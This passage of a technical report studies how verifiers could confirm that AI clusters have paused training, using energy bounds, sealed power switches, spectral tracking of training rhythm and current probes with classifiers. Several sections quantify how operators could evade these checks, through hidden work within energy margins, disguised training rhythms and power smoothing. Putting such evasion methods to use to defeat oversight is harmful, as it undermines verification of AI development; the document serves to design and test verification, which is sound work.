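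A large cluster that resumed full training would be obvious on any of these meters. Excluding cooling, 100,000 H100s in 12,500 such nodes would draw about 23 MW when idle and 99 MW when training the language model. But an energy reading might miss an operator using a small share of the cluster, or using all of it lightly.

### The bound on hidden work

Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much hidden work could go undetected in an energy reading. They assume that the verifier trusts the meter and knows the declared work really ran, and that the operator controls everything else. The verifier has to confirm the declared work separately, for instance by matching energy to tokens served.

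Over a period of time, the machine uses energy E in three ways:

E = rD + qH + E₀

D is the number of operations in the declared work, and r is the average energy each one uses. H is the number of hidden operations, each using energy q. E₀ is overhead, the energy the machine would use without doing any work. The verifier knows E and D but has only ranges for r and E₀, and a lowest plausible value for q.

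An honest operator could have used as much as r_max·D + E₀,max, so the verifier can object only to a total above that. A cheating operator exploits the margin. It does the declared work as cheaply as it can, at r_min per operation, keeps the overhead at its minimum, and spends the energy it has saved on the cheapest possible hidden operations. The most it can hide is therefore:

H = [(r_max − r_min)·D + (E₀,max − E₀,min)] ÷ q_min

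It is easier to compare machines if H is a share of M, the number of operations that the machine could complete in the period at its published top speed, in the number format of the declared work. Writing u for D/M, the declared use of the machine, gives:

H/M = [u(r_max − r_min) + ΔP₀/F] ÷ q_min

Here ΔP₀ is the uncertainty in overhead power, in watts, and F is the machine's top speed, in operations per second. In words, the bound is the declared use times the uncertainty in its energy per operation, plus the uncertainty in overhead, all divided by the lowest energy per operation of hidden work.

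The hidden work also needs machine time, and the declared work leaves only the fraction 1 − u free. This caps H/M at (1 − u)γ, where γ is how many times faster the hardware runs in the hidden work's number format than in the declared work's. The bound is the smaller of the two limits. Higher declared use makes hidden work easier to conceal but leaves less machine time for it.

### Why the energy cost is so uncertain

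Chips use energy when their transistors switch, and how much they switch depends on the data. Multiplying zeros changes few bits, so it uses little energy. In contrast, Kimpson and colleagues used two complementary bit patterns to flip every input bit at each step. On the A100, the choice of data alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 1.88.

The number format matters more. Going from 8-bit integers to 32-bit floating-point numbers raised the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. Fetching data from the main memory beside the chip instead of the chip's own fast memory changed it by only 4%, although that was for work that does a lot of arithmetic with each number it fetches. The voltage could add a factor of about 1.5, but this is an estimate from device physics, because the cluster's settings prevented Kimpson and colleagues from controlling the clock speed.

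For the declared work, they assumed the verifier could confirm a 16-bit format, which narrowed the range to 1.10–2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation.

A different experiment measured the energy used by hidden work. In each ten-second window, the chip did a fixed amount of declared work, then a varying amount of hidden work, and then sat idle for the rest. Comparing the windows gave the extra energy per hidden operation, excluding the baseline power the chip would have drawn anyway. The least energy-intensive hidden work, 8-bit multiplications of zeros, used at least 0.51 picojoules per operation.

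### From 1.16 machines to 0.059

With these values, the bound is greatest when the declared work occupies 42% of the machine. At that point, the energy reading can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the machine could do in the declared format. The figure can exceed one because an A100's published top speed with 8-bit integers is twice its speed with 16-bit numbers.

Real operators may be unable to reach this worst case, which puts every uncertain quantity at its most favourable value at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tried cheating themselves, using pairs of ten-second runs with the same declared operations. The honest run performed those operations on data that took a lot of energy to process, while the cheating run switched to data that took less and used the energy saved for hidden work. The test raised an alarm only if a run used more energy than the honest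 average plus three standard deviations, a threshold that would wrongly flag about one honest run in 740 if the readings were normally distributed.

Hidden work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity passed this test when the declared work occupied only about a fifth of the machine. The true limit is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. Anywhere in that range, the meter alone is a weak check on a working machine.

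In theory, more information lets the verifier tighten the bound considerably. If the verifier reruns the declared work on its own hardware and measures the energy used, the bound falls to 0.34. Hidden multiplications of zeros are harmless, so Kimpson and colleagues also measured real work by running a layer of an open language model on actual text in 8-bit integers. This used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. Assuming that hidden work uses at least this much energy reduces the bound to 0.071. Also excluding overhead levels that a loaded card couldn't have reduces it to 0.059.

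A verifier can't get the bound down to 0.059 today. Rerunning the work helps only if the verifier knows what clock speed the operator's chips ran at, and Kimpson and colleagues don't consider any method of learning this ready for use. Without the clock speed, the bound stays near one. They also took their readings from on-chip counters on one GPU model, while a real verifier would meter the power supply, where readings also include the power used by fans and lost in conversion.

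### The same bound for a machine that should be idle

A claim to be idle removes much of this difficulty. Declared use is zero, so the uncertainty about the cost of declared work drops out and only the overhead remains. Stretching the range of idle readings by a meter error of 5% in each direction gives an uncertainty of 41.2 watts. With a top speed of 312 × 10¹² operations per second, the bound is:

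H/M = 41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 10⁻¹² × 312 × 10¹²) = 41.2 ÷ 159 ≈ 0.26

The cap on machine time is 2, so it has no effect here. On a half-busy machine, the energy limit would be about 1.33, so the lower cap of 1.0 would apply. If the energy reading were the only check, an operator that declares its machines half busy could therefore hide up to four times as much work as one that declares them idle.

Even 0.26 overstates what a cheat could hide, because it again assumes that the hidden operations are multiplications of zeros. Using the energy figure for the language model layer, 2.53 picojoules, lowers the bound to about 0.05. Latif and colleagues' node gives a rough check. An uncertainty of 41.2 watts for each of eight GPUs comes to 330 watts per node, while training draws 6.06 kW more than idling. The uncertainty across about eighteen idle nodes would therefore conceal one node training at full power,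 again around 5%, although this calculation mixes figures from two kinds of GPU.

During an 11-day pause, an operator using 5% of a cluster's capacity could do as much work as the whole cluster does in about 13 hours. This is probably too little to matter for the largest runs, but a smaller job could make substantial progress.

The verifier can tighten the bound further by asking how long the cluster has been idle. Much of the 41.2-watt uncertainty comes from the reading taken just after heavy work, and an operator that says its chips have been idle for a week can't blame a high reading on work that ended seconds ago. Using the median reading for each idle state, instead of the extremes, cuts the uncertainty to 23.9 watts and lowers the bound for the hidden work that draws the least power from 0.26 to 0.15.

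The verifier can also test a claim that the cards are empty. Allowing for a 5% error, the lowest reading for an empty A100 could be as high as 66 watts, while the lowest for one with a program loaded would be at least 69.7 watts, so a meter on the card could detect the program even before it did any work. But the margin is thin, cards and room temperatures vary, and an operator could lower the clock speed to reduce a loaded card's power draw.

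All this applies to one accelerator. Kimpson and colleagues don't extend the bound to a whole site, where the operator can spread work unevenly and the meter also registers cooling and other equipment. Before relying on a site reading, the verifier should record the cluster's power draw while inspectors can confirm that it is idle, preferably in both warm and cool weather. The verifier can then compare later readings with this baseline to detect any excess.

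### Cutting the power and sealing the supply

If the operator cuts the power to the servers, that also removes the uncertainty in their overhead. Chips can't compute without electricity, so the bound on hidden work falls to zero for every machine on that supply. The verifier no longer needs to know the clock speed or how much energy an operation uses.

Metering is also much easier when the supply should carry no power. With an idle load of 23 MW, a 1% error is about 230 kW, enough to hide 38 nodes (around 300 accelerators) training at full power. With no expected load, a single idle node drawing 1.86 kW would stand out. The meter therefore has to detect small loads, but it doesn't have to measure large ones accurately.

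The operator should open the switches or circuit breakers that feed the racks while an inspector watches. The inspector can then confirm that the meter downstream of them reads zero. Shutting the servers down in software is not enough, because a server that is still plugged in usually keeps a small management controller running, which draws a little power and lets staff switch the machine back on remotely.

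A tamper-evident seal keeps that result valid after the inspector leaves. The inspector locks the switch open and fits a numbered seal that nobody can remove without visible damage. Nuclear inspectors similarly use seals to check that nobody has touched stored material between visits. A seal doesn't stop anyone from closing the switch, and the inspector would find out only at the next visit, which could be too late if visits are a month apart. A meter that sends its readings to the verifier can alert them at once. If the meter loses contact, the inspector can still check the seal.

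Every source of power needs the same treatment. The Federation of American Scientists identified three substations, gas turbines and rows of backup generators at Colossus. At Abilene, SynMax counted ten gas-fired units with a combined capacity of 360 MW. Batteries could also run some servers for a time. Sealing only the grid connection would leave the other sources available. Sealing the switches close to the racks is safer, because power from every source has to pass through them.

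An operator that also serves customers from the same hall will object to cutting the power, since that would stop the service. It could move the service to a few rows that stay on and let the inspector seal the rest. The harder task of determining what the chips are doing would then be limited to those few rows. Someone could still take servers out of a sealed row and plug them in elsewhere without touching the switch, so the inspector should also seal the racks, or record the serial numbers of the accelerators and count them again at the next visit.

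## Finding the rhythm of training in a site's power

A row of accelerators serving customers can draw as much power as a row that is training a model, so total energy use isn't enough to tell them apart. The timing of the power draw is more informative, because the chips in a large training job work and pause together about once a second. A meter outside the computers can detect that rhythm if it takes readings fast enough.

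### Why training leaves a narrow line

Engineers can describe any record of changing power as a sum of smooth waves of different frequencies. A power spectrum shows the strength of each wave. A swing that repeats at a steady pace puts most of its energy at one frequency, which appears in the spectrum as a narrow peak, or line. One hertz (Hz) is one cycle a second, so a job that completes an iteration every second has a line at 1 Hz. It also has weaker lines at 2 Hz, 3 Hz and so on, because the power jumps between two levels instead of rising and falling smoothly.

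The size of the line follows from a few figures for the H100 in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026). The chip draws 700 watts at full load and about 100 watts when idle. Allowing for losses in the power supply, each pause lowers the draw on the grid by 667 watts. If the chip computes for a fraction d of each iteration, the wave at the iteration frequency has the amplitude

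a = (2 × 667 ÷ π) × sin(πd)

which is about 249 watts when d is 0.8. With 100,000 chips in step, the whole swing is 66.7 MW and the wave at the iteration frequency has an amplitude of 24.9 MW.

If the same 100,000 waves started at random moments, they would mostly cancel, and their sum would typically be about 249 × √100,000 watts, or 79 kW. Independent serving copies are even harder to pick out because they don't share a frequency either, so whatever doesn't cancel spreads over a wide range of frequencies instead of forming a line.

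### Swings on real sites

Meta reported in 2024 that when chips paused together during Llama 3 training, a data centre's power could change by tens of megawatts. *The Unseen AI Disruptions for Power Grids* (Li, Mughees et al., 2024) warned that a training job could go from a cold start to a peak of tens of megawatts almost instantly, while local grids can typically follow changes of only a few megawatts within a minute.

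Choukse and colleagues have since published power readings that show this rhythm. In a large production job on H100 servers, most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz. By 2025 they put the power swings of the largest jobs at tens or hundreds of megawatts. Uptime Intelligence reports that the load at training sites changes in large steps every few seconds, and that inference does not create similar patterns.

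Instruments outside the site can also detect the rhythm. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review that has not yet been peer reviewed, describes a case from Dominion, a utility in Virginia. Dominion had a year of records from synchrophasors, which measure the grid's voltage and current many times a second. Its engineers first mistook some regular power swings for a stability problem, then recognised them as a computing workload that cycled at about 0.40 Hz, or once every 2.5 seconds. Cheerla discusses the case among the effects of synchronised training. Nobody was looking for AI work in those records, which makes the case stronger evidence that an outside instrument can find such a cycle.

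### Simulating a site

In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues published the most detailed test so far of whether a verifier could use this rhythm to check an operator's claim to be serving inference. They had no recordings from a real multi-GPU site, so every trace came from a simulation.

They took the training part from Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, who had built it to study the stability of the grid. In the version that Kimpson and colleagues used, iteration number i lasts

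Tᵢ = 1 ÷ [f₀ × gᵢ × (1 + ξᵢ)]

Here f₀ is the job's base iteration rate, between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. Ko and Zhu chose that range because reports of grid disturbances had linked AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz. The term ξᵢ is a random variation of about 10% from one iteration to the next. The job draws full power for the first 55–80% of each iteration and about 30% less for the rest.

Kimpson and colleagues added the term gᵢ, which makes the cadence drift slowly and then return. Training runs only as fast as its slowest chip, so an overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow the whole job by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature shifts the speed by another 1–2% over a day.

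In the simulation, one dominant training job takes 90% of the site's AI power, and four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. In the innocent version, serving replaces the dominant job while the eight small jobs continue. An alarm therefore means that a dominant training run is under way, and a site that passes the test may still be training small models.

The simulated serving load is based on less evidence. Ko and Zhu left serving out because they expected it to be small, intermittent and on separate low-power hardware. Kimpson and colleagues built their own version, with random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 Hz for decode, slow changes in the strength of those fluctuations as the mix of requests varies, and a brief pulse for prefill every 12.5 seconds on average. They deliberately made it noisy by simulating a single serving copy, with no other copies to cancel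 its fluctuations. In the frequency range the test covers, the serving load's fluctuations have more total power than those of training, but its strongest frequency stands out from its neighbours only about a tenth as much. They therefore test for a narrow peak, because a test based on the size of the swings would fail here.

No one has properly compared either half of the simulation with a real site. Ko and Zhu found that their training profiles resembled published traces, and researchers at Amazon's cloud business and Meta told them that the behaviour matched their experience, but the operators do not share their detailed measurements. Kimpson and colleagues have not compared their serving model with measured traces. The assumed 30% drop in power probably makes detection harder than it would be in practice. It is much shallower than the drop from 700 watts to 100 in the H100 figures, so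 an undisguised job might have a stronger line than the simulated one.

### Following a line that drifts

Each simulated recording lasts five minutes and contains 20 readings a second. The analysis first cuts the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and computes a spectrum for each frame. The result is a spectrogram, a grid of time against frequency in which each cell holds the strength of one frequency in one frame. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 Hz apart, so the search band from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz contains 23 cells in each frame.

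The next step is to compare each cell with the others in its frame:

L = ln(strength of the cell ÷ median strength in the frame)

A cell ten times as strong as the median scores 2.3 whether the site is drawing a lot of power or a little, so a general rise in load doesn't count as a line.

A tracker then looks for the best path through the grid from the first frame to the last, choosing one frequency per frame. It adds up the scores of the cells on the path and subtracts one point for every cell by which the path moves up or down between frames:

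V = (sum of L along the path − total number of cells moved) ÷ 36

A real line scores high in nearly every frame. If it drifts by one cell, the path can follow it and lose only one point, which is worthwhile if the new cell is more than about 2.7 times as strong as the old one. In noise, the strongest cell jumps around at random, so a path that followed it would lose most of its gains to penalties.

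There are 23³⁶ possible paths, roughly 10⁴⁹, but the computer doesn't have to try them all, because the best path to any cell must extend the best path to some cell in the frame before. The program keeps only 23 candidates at a time and finds the best path exactly with about 18,500 comparisons. This method, the Viterbi algorithm, also helps sonar operators follow the hum of a ship's engine and physicists search for faint, steady gravitational waves.

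The tracker finds a best path in any recording, even one of pure noise, so the verifier needs a threshold for V. Kimpson and colleagues scored 200 simulated recordings that contained no training and set the threshold so that no more than two exceeded it, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. In one example, a serving load scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91. With only 200 recordings, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be three times as high, even if real sites behaved exactly like the simulated ones.

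When the operator did not try to hide training, the tracker detected every run if the cadence was steady or drifted by up to 0.4 Hz. It detected 99% of runs with 0.8 Hz of drift and 96% with 1.5 Hz, the most the simulation allowed. A benchmark test given the exact spectra of both kinds of load detected every run, so lacking this information lowered the tracker's detection rate by at most four percentage points.

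Tests designed for a line that stays at one frequency did much worse. A matched filter, which looks for the tallest peak in the recording's spectrum, detected 98% of runs with no drift, 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% with 0.4 Hz. It analyses the recording in segments of about 51 seconds, and a line that moves during a segment spreads across many frequencies. A second standard method, the harmonic F-test, never detected more than 3% of runs. It requires the line to stay perfectly regular for the whole five minutes, and ordinary variation between iterations prevents that.

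Daily temperature changes would move a 1 Hz line by only 0.01 or 0.02 Hz, which the simpler matched filter might tolerate. A failing network link could move it by 0.1 Hz or more. Since a verifier can't know in advance which will happen, the tracker is the safer choice.

A slow cadence is a bigger problem than a drifting one. The tracker's search starts at 0.3 Hz, which would include Dominion's 0.40 Hz cycle, but training can be slower. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* assumes iterations of one to ten seconds, or 0.1 to 1 Hz, and Choukse and colleagues report cycles that last tens of seconds. A verifier could extend the search downwards but would need longer frames, because 16 seconds holds fewer than two cycles at 0.1 Hz. The simulation also leaves out reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August 2026, in which generation takes up part of each cycle.

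### How fast the meter must be

Many power meters report an average over a short period, and averaging weakens fast swings. Suppose that the power swings as cos(2πft), where f is the frequency, and that the meter averages over the previous τ seconds. Its reading at time t is

(1/τ) ∫ cos(2πfs) ds, from s = t − τ to s = t

which works out as

[sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)] × cos(2πf(t − τ/2))

The wave keeps its frequency, but it is delayed by half a window and its amplitude is multiplied by the factor in square brackets. For a 1 Hz wave and a half-second window, the factor is sin(π/2) ÷ (π/2), or 0.64. With a one-second window, it is sin(π) ÷ π, which is zero.

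A meter that averages over one second would show a flat load however large a 1 Hz swing was. Each one-second window contains one full cycle of the swing, wherever the window begins, so the high and low parts always average to the same value. The weaker lines at 2 Hz and 3 Hz disappear too, because the window holds a whole number of their cycles.

Averaging only partly removes lines at other frequencies. A one-second average leaves 64% of a line at 0.5 Hz and 21% of one at 1.5 Hz. This explains why the tracker's detection rate in the simulation dropped to 32% with that window rather than to zero. With a half-second window, it was 94%. The factor first reaches zero when f equals 1/τ, so the window must be shorter than about 0.6 seconds to keep that point above 1.7 Hz, the top of the search band.

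The meter must also take more than two readings in each cycle to identify a frequency, so a meter that reads twice a second can identify only frequencies below 1 Hz. A faster line appears in its readings at a false lower frequency, so 1.4 Hz looks like 0.6 Hz. The tracker can still use a line at the wrong frequency, and it detected nearly every run when the meter took two or more readings a second. With one reading a second the detection rate was 33%, and with one every two seconds it was no better than chance.

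Kimpson and colleagues therefore give the minimum as a meter that samples at 2 Hz or faster and averages over half a second or less. A verifier buying a meter should ask for faster sampling. Many instruments filter out fast changes to prevent false frequencies, and with such a filter the meter needs at least 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band. Without one, slow sampling can make a faster oscillation appear inside the search band. Cheerla describes an oscillation at about 14.7 Hz that Dominion detected for about two hours, and that a data centre's owner traced to its backup power units. A meter that took two instantaneous readings a second would show that oscillation at 0.7 Hz, in the middle of the search band. At 20 readings a second, it would appear at 5.3 Hz, outside the band the tracker searches.

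These measurements don't require special equipment, but a site's existing meters may not take readings often enough. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes the power monitoring at a Meta site with 83,000 GPUs. The system was designed to prevent overloads, which requires readings about once a second, and that is too slow to detect a 1 Hz line.

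| Instrument | How often it takes readings | Fast enough for the tracker? |
|---|---|---|
| Synchrophasor on the grid | 30 or 60 times a second | Yes |
| Meta's own power monitoring | Every 1 to 3 seconds | No |
| Utility's billing meter | About every 15 minutes | No |

A grid company with synchrophasors near a large AI site may already have suitable records, including some from before the operator announced its pause.

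### From five minutes to a day

A verifier who has a whole day of readings can combine its 288 five-minute windows into one verdict. The day-long test first converts the score of each window into a p-value, by comparing it with the scores of 5,000 simulated innocent windows:

p = (1 + number of innocent windows that scored at least as high) ÷ 5,001

A small p means that few innocent windows looked so much like training. The test then converts p into a multiplier:

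e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

The verifier starts with the number 1, multiplies it by e after every window, and raises the alarm when the product passes 1,000.

The strongest possible window scores higher than all 5,000 non-training windows. Its p-value is 1/5,001, so its multiplier is √5,001 ÷ 2, or about 35.4. Two such windows give 35.4 × 35.4 ≈ 1,250, which is over the limit, so an undisguised training run could trigger the alarm after ten minutes.

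The multiplier has this form because it limits false alarms. On an innocent site, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average multiplier is

∫₀¹ 1/(2√p) dp = 1

The product then behaves like the money of a gambler who stakes everything on one fair bet after another, so on average it doesn't grow. The chance that it ever reaches 1,000 times its starting value is at most 1 in 1,000, no matter when the verifier stops watching. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 2,000 innocent days and got three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

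The guarantee also makes the alarm slower to detect training that begins partway through a pause. Any window with a p above 0.25 makes the product smaller, and most windows at a site that isn't training have a p that high. The typical window shrinks the product by about 18%, so after one day without training it is down to around 10⁻²⁴. If the operator then began to train, it would take about 18 of the strongest windows, or an hour and a half, to set off the alarm. After a week without training, it would take more than nine hours. The verifier can avoid this delay by resetting the product to 1 every morning. The risk of a false alarm is then at most 1 in 1,000 for each day, or about 1% over an 11-day pause.

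An operator can also try to disguise the rhythm. Of the methods that Kimpson and colleagues tried, the best evaded the day-long test in 13% of 200 simulated runs, and nearly all of those runs would have stayed undetected however long the verifier watched. In experiments with a small language model of 30 million weights, the disguised training needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, and some retuning of the training settings reduced this only to 81%. If a frontier model needed 93% more compute too, which nobody has shown, a run of 29 days would take about 56. That delay might deter an operator racing its rivals, but perhaps not one that mainly wanted to keep a run going during a pause.

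### Innocent loads that look like training

The tracker detects a persistent rhythm but not its cause. To find out how serious this limitation is, Kimpson and colleagues built a set of three more elaborate detectors that examined several features of the power trace, such as the shape of each cycle. All three separated ordinary training from ordinary serving perfectly. The researchers then tested them on five kinds of work that involve no training, and every detector flagged all five as training in at least 97% of recordings.

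Two of the five were near-copies of training. One computed gradients without updating the model, and the other ran the complete training cycle and discarded the result. An operator with something to hide has no reason to run either. The other three could plausibly occur on an honest site: a non-AI program that repeats a heavy calculation, a power controller that oscillates, and a serving load whose requests come in regular waves.

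A faster meter wouldn't help with any of these cases, because no test based on power can distinguish two kinds of work that draw it in exactly the same pattern. The serving jobs most likely to be mistaken for training are those that have little to do with live customers. Machines that only run prefill under constant load repeat much the same work again and again, as do overnight batch jobs that process similar documents.

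Power controllers should cause less trouble on a large site. A single A100 has its own slow power oscillation when its load varies, but the controllers on separate chips aren't synchronized, so their oscillations should largely cancel.

Physicists who search for gravitational waves have a similar problem with lines from their own instruments, so they keep a catalogue of known lines to ignore. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could do the same for each site. The verifier would first need access to study the site's hardware, and a dishonest operator that knew what was in the catalogue could exploit it.

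The day-long test is especially vulnerable to such jobs because its guarantee holds only if false alarms on an innocent site occur independently. A batch job with a regular rhythm produces high scores in one window after another, so the product could pass 1,000 in ten minutes. If the operator blames an alarm on a batch job, the verifier can rerun that job on trusted machines and check whether the same rhythm appears.

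Some sites may also be allowed to do a limited amount of training. The permitted jobs produce lines too, and the tracker can't determine which job a line comes from or how large that job is.

### Power smoothing installed for the grid's sake

Grid companies worry about the same regular power swings that help a verifier detect training. Long transmission lines and generators have natural frequencies, and a large load that swings at one of those frequencies can build up a damaging oscillation. Choukse and colleagues describe how, in January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida drove oscillations across the eastern United States with a swing of about 200 MW, which is less than the largest training jobs could produce.

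Some utilities therefore limit how much a site's power can fluctuate. According to Cheerla, Southern Company allows no more than 10 MW between 0.1 and 5 Hz, measured in steps of 0.1 Hz. If that limit applies to the amplitude of the wave, an unsmoothed job on about 40,000 H100s would reach it, and a larger one would need smoothing. Such a limit still leaves a signal to detect, since a compliant site could have a spectral line of nearly 10 MW.

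Some operators go much further than the rule requires. At Meta's site, the chips run a second program alongside training that does pointless arithmetic to keep power up when training's draw falls. The program, which engineers turn on with a single setting, can draw up to 800 watts on each GPU and yields the chip when it detects that training needs it. Ardestani and colleagues report that it removed the training pulses completely across a whole region and slowed training by less than 3%. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program that reacts to a pause within about five milliseconds. NVIDIA's GB200 chips have built-in smoothing that can limit how quickly their power changes and keep it above a set minimum.

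Batteries are the other approach. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a power supply for each rack that uses filters and batteries to stretch millisecond changes in power over 30 seconds or more. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (2026) simulates a design that focuses on removing swings near 0.5 Hz, where its model grid is most vulnerable. That frequency lies within the tracker's search band.

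Smoothing undermines the reassuring figure of 93%. An operator that smooths its power to help the grid, at an overhead of perhaps 3%, may also remove the spectral line without intending to deceive anyone. Kimpson and colleagues simulated filling the gaps, and the tracker detected every run in every setting they tried. But the simulated power level still changed slightly from one iteration to the next, and the tracker may have detected those changes. Meta's published trace shows no pulses, and it isn't known whether the tracker would find anything in it.

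The verifier should therefore ask about smoothing before relying on the absence of a spectral line. An operator that only serves customers has less need for smoothing, so it should explain any heavy use of it. Turning smoothing off for an announced test would achieve little, because the operator could stop training during the test.

### Where to put the meter

How well smoothing hides training depends on where it happens relative to the meter. A battery that serves a whole site flattens the load only on the grid side, so a meter between the battery and the racks can still pick up the rhythm. The battery's own activity also reveals the training, because it has to charge and discharge in time with it. Filler programs run on the chip, so the accelerator's power draw is already smooth at its supply cable, and no meter further upstream can recover the rhythm.

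| Where the smoothing happens | Where a meter could still find the rhythm |
|---|---|
| Battery for the site or for a row | Between the battery and the racks, or on the battery's own connection |
| Battery or filter inside each rack | Inside the rack, between the battery and the servers |
| On the chip | Nowhere on the power supply, if the smoothing is complete |

At Meta's site, one meter could cover the grid connection and 60 could cover the main switchboards, but metering closer to the chips would require a large installation. The site has five buildings with four halls each, and every hall has three main switchboards. Each switchboard supplies about 3 MW and feeds roughly 1,400 GPUs. The smaller panels below them supply up to 197.5 kW each, and the site must have more than 700 of those.

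A single meter at the grid connection has other weaknesses. Cheerla points out that a site that switches to its backup supply can look, from the grid, exactly like one that has reduced its work. A small training job may also go undetected among the serving copies. Kimpson and colleagues found that the tracker still caught every run when the dominant job's share of the AI load fell to a fifth, but the rest of the load in that simulation was other training and fine-tuning jobs, which have rhythms too, so the result is weak evidence that the tracker could find a small job underneath a large amount of serving. In a separate test, their more elaborate detectors caught a run that shared the meter equally with unrelated work.

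Meters on the switchboards avoid most of these problems. They sit below the backup generators, and a job that draws 5% of the site's power could dominate the few switchboards that feed it. Their readings could also be compared. If several switchboards show a line at the same frequency and their swings stay exactly in time, the likely cause is one job running across all of them, because swings from separate power controllers would drift out of step. Kimpson and colleagues worked with a single meter, so this remains to be tried, but it would be a natural addition to the measurements they plan to make on real clusters when they have the equipment.

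## Measuring current at the accelerator

A site meter measures the combined power draw of thousands of accelerators, so it can detect only the slow fluctuations they share. A current probe on the power cable of one accelerator records much faster changes, which differ between the steps of a training iteration. It can therefore detect training on a single accelerator, whatever the neighbouring ones are doing. However, the verifier needs access to the inside of the servers and has to choose which of perhaps 100,000 accelerators to measure.

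### What the probe picks up

Two studies from 2026 tested such a probe on an NVIDIA H200 NVL, a plug-in card with its own power cable. Amodo Design, which runs GPUs fitted with sensors for security research, hosted the hardware for both. The probe is a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that closes around the cable. A changing current I produces a changing magnetic field, which induces a voltage in the loop:

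V = M × dI/dt

Electronics integrate the coil's voltage over time and divide by M, a constant of the coil, to recover the current. The coil can be installed without cutting the cable, and the software on the chip can't change the reading.

A steady current induces no voltage, and the coil in both studies responds only to changes faster than 34 Hz. It therefore can't measure the small difference in steady power between an empty chip and one with a paused job, for which the verifier needs a power meter. It can't pick up a 1 Hz rhythm directly either. The researchers recovered slow patterns from the envelope, which is the strength of the fast fluctuations in each short stretch of the recording. For n readings i₁ to iₙ:

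e = √[(i₁² + i₂² + … + iₙ²) ÷ n]

If each stretch lasts two milliseconds, the envelope has 500 values a second, which is enough to show when the chip moves from one step of an iteration to the next.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) identifies the weight update, which serving does not involve, as the clearest mark of training. The forward and backward passes multiply large matrices, as prefill does. In the update, the chip instead fetches every weight from memory along with its gradient and optimiser state, does a little arithmetic and writes the results back. Memory speed probably limits this step, so the arithmetic units mostly wait and the current dips briefly but deeply.

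This dip comes from updating the weights, which a chip has to do even when it trains a small model alone and exchanges no gradients. The drop in power that a site meter can detect comes instead from chips waiting while they exchange gradients.

The probe doesn't have to be especially fast. Gargiulo and Kulp took nearly ten million readings a second, but almost all the fluctuation they found was below 20,000 Hz. When they reduced the rate to about 38,000 readings a second, their test's accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%. A slower probe could be easier for an operator to accept because it should reveal less. Researchers have used similar physical measurements to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, and even to reconstruct users' text, though neither study measured how much less a slower probe would reveal.

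### Teaching a classifier with examples of training

Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to judge from readings like these whether work is permitted. In what they call the default approach, the verifier runs many kinds of permitted and prohibited work on its own chips, labels the recordings and uses them to train a classifier, a program that sorts new recordings into the same categories. The verifier then applies the classifier to recordings from the operator's chips.

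The alternative, which Kimpson calls a signature check, starts on the operator's own hardware. Inspectors get temporary access to the code, confirm that the chips are doing approved work and record the sensor readings it produces. After that they need only the sensor, and they investigate any reading that differs from the recorded signature.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested the default approach on 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, recording each during inference and three kinds of training. They also recorded 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU. They recorded each case ten times for five seconds, which gave 930 traces.

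Their classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. It uses 30 measurements of each trace, such as how the fluctuations divide among frequency bands and how often the envelope repeats. None of these depends on how large the current is. One set of trees separates AI work from other work, and another separates training from inference. On models that were not in its training data, the classifier labeled 97% of traces correctly. Labeling every trace as training would have been correct 55% of the time.

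The recordings were simpler than real use. Each trace contained one workload running in a loop, and every training trace included at least one complete weight update. The largest jobs can take tens of seconds per iteration, so many five-second traces of them would contain no update. The inference traces also resembled prefill and included no decode.

A day contains 17,280 five-second windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about 173 false alarms a day from one honestly used chip.

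Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 traces of training disguised as inference, using four disguises. The table gives the detection rates as ranges across the 17 models.

| Training | Classifier taught no disguises | Classifier taught the other three disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 94–100% | 100% |
| The three disguises that were easier to detect | 74–100% | At least 99% |
| The hardest disguise | 30–74% | 48–88% |
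| The hardest disguise, with an extra test for the weight update | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The extra test looks for the dip itself, because an event so brief barely changes measurements that cover the whole five seconds. It compares the lowest 20-millisecond average of the envelope with the envelope's median:

depth = 1 − (lowest 20 ms average ÷ median)

A flat trace has a depth near zero. In the hardest disguise, the typical depth was still 0.68, well above the thresholds of 0.32 to 0.47 that Gargiulo and Kulp used. The test also requires the dip to consist mainly of low frequencies, so that a moment of idleness isn't counted as an update. They chose the thresholds so that the test would add no false alarms on their existing recordings, but it did add some on recordings they hadn't used to set the thresholds.

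The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp list the slowdown. At those rates, a 29-day run would take 40 to 94 days. The hardest disguise slowed training by 34% to 69%, and it also restricts how much of the model the training can change. Scher and Thiergart had suggested that an operator might evade a classifier by making training about 20% slower. These four disguises slowed training more than that and mostly failed, but an operator that knew exactly which test it faced might find a disguise with a smaller slowdown.

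### Teaching a detector only the declared work

A verifier that uses a signature check doesn't have to anticipate disguises, because the check treats anything unlike the declared work as suspicious. To test this, Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 while it ran a small language model of 168 million weights. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling.

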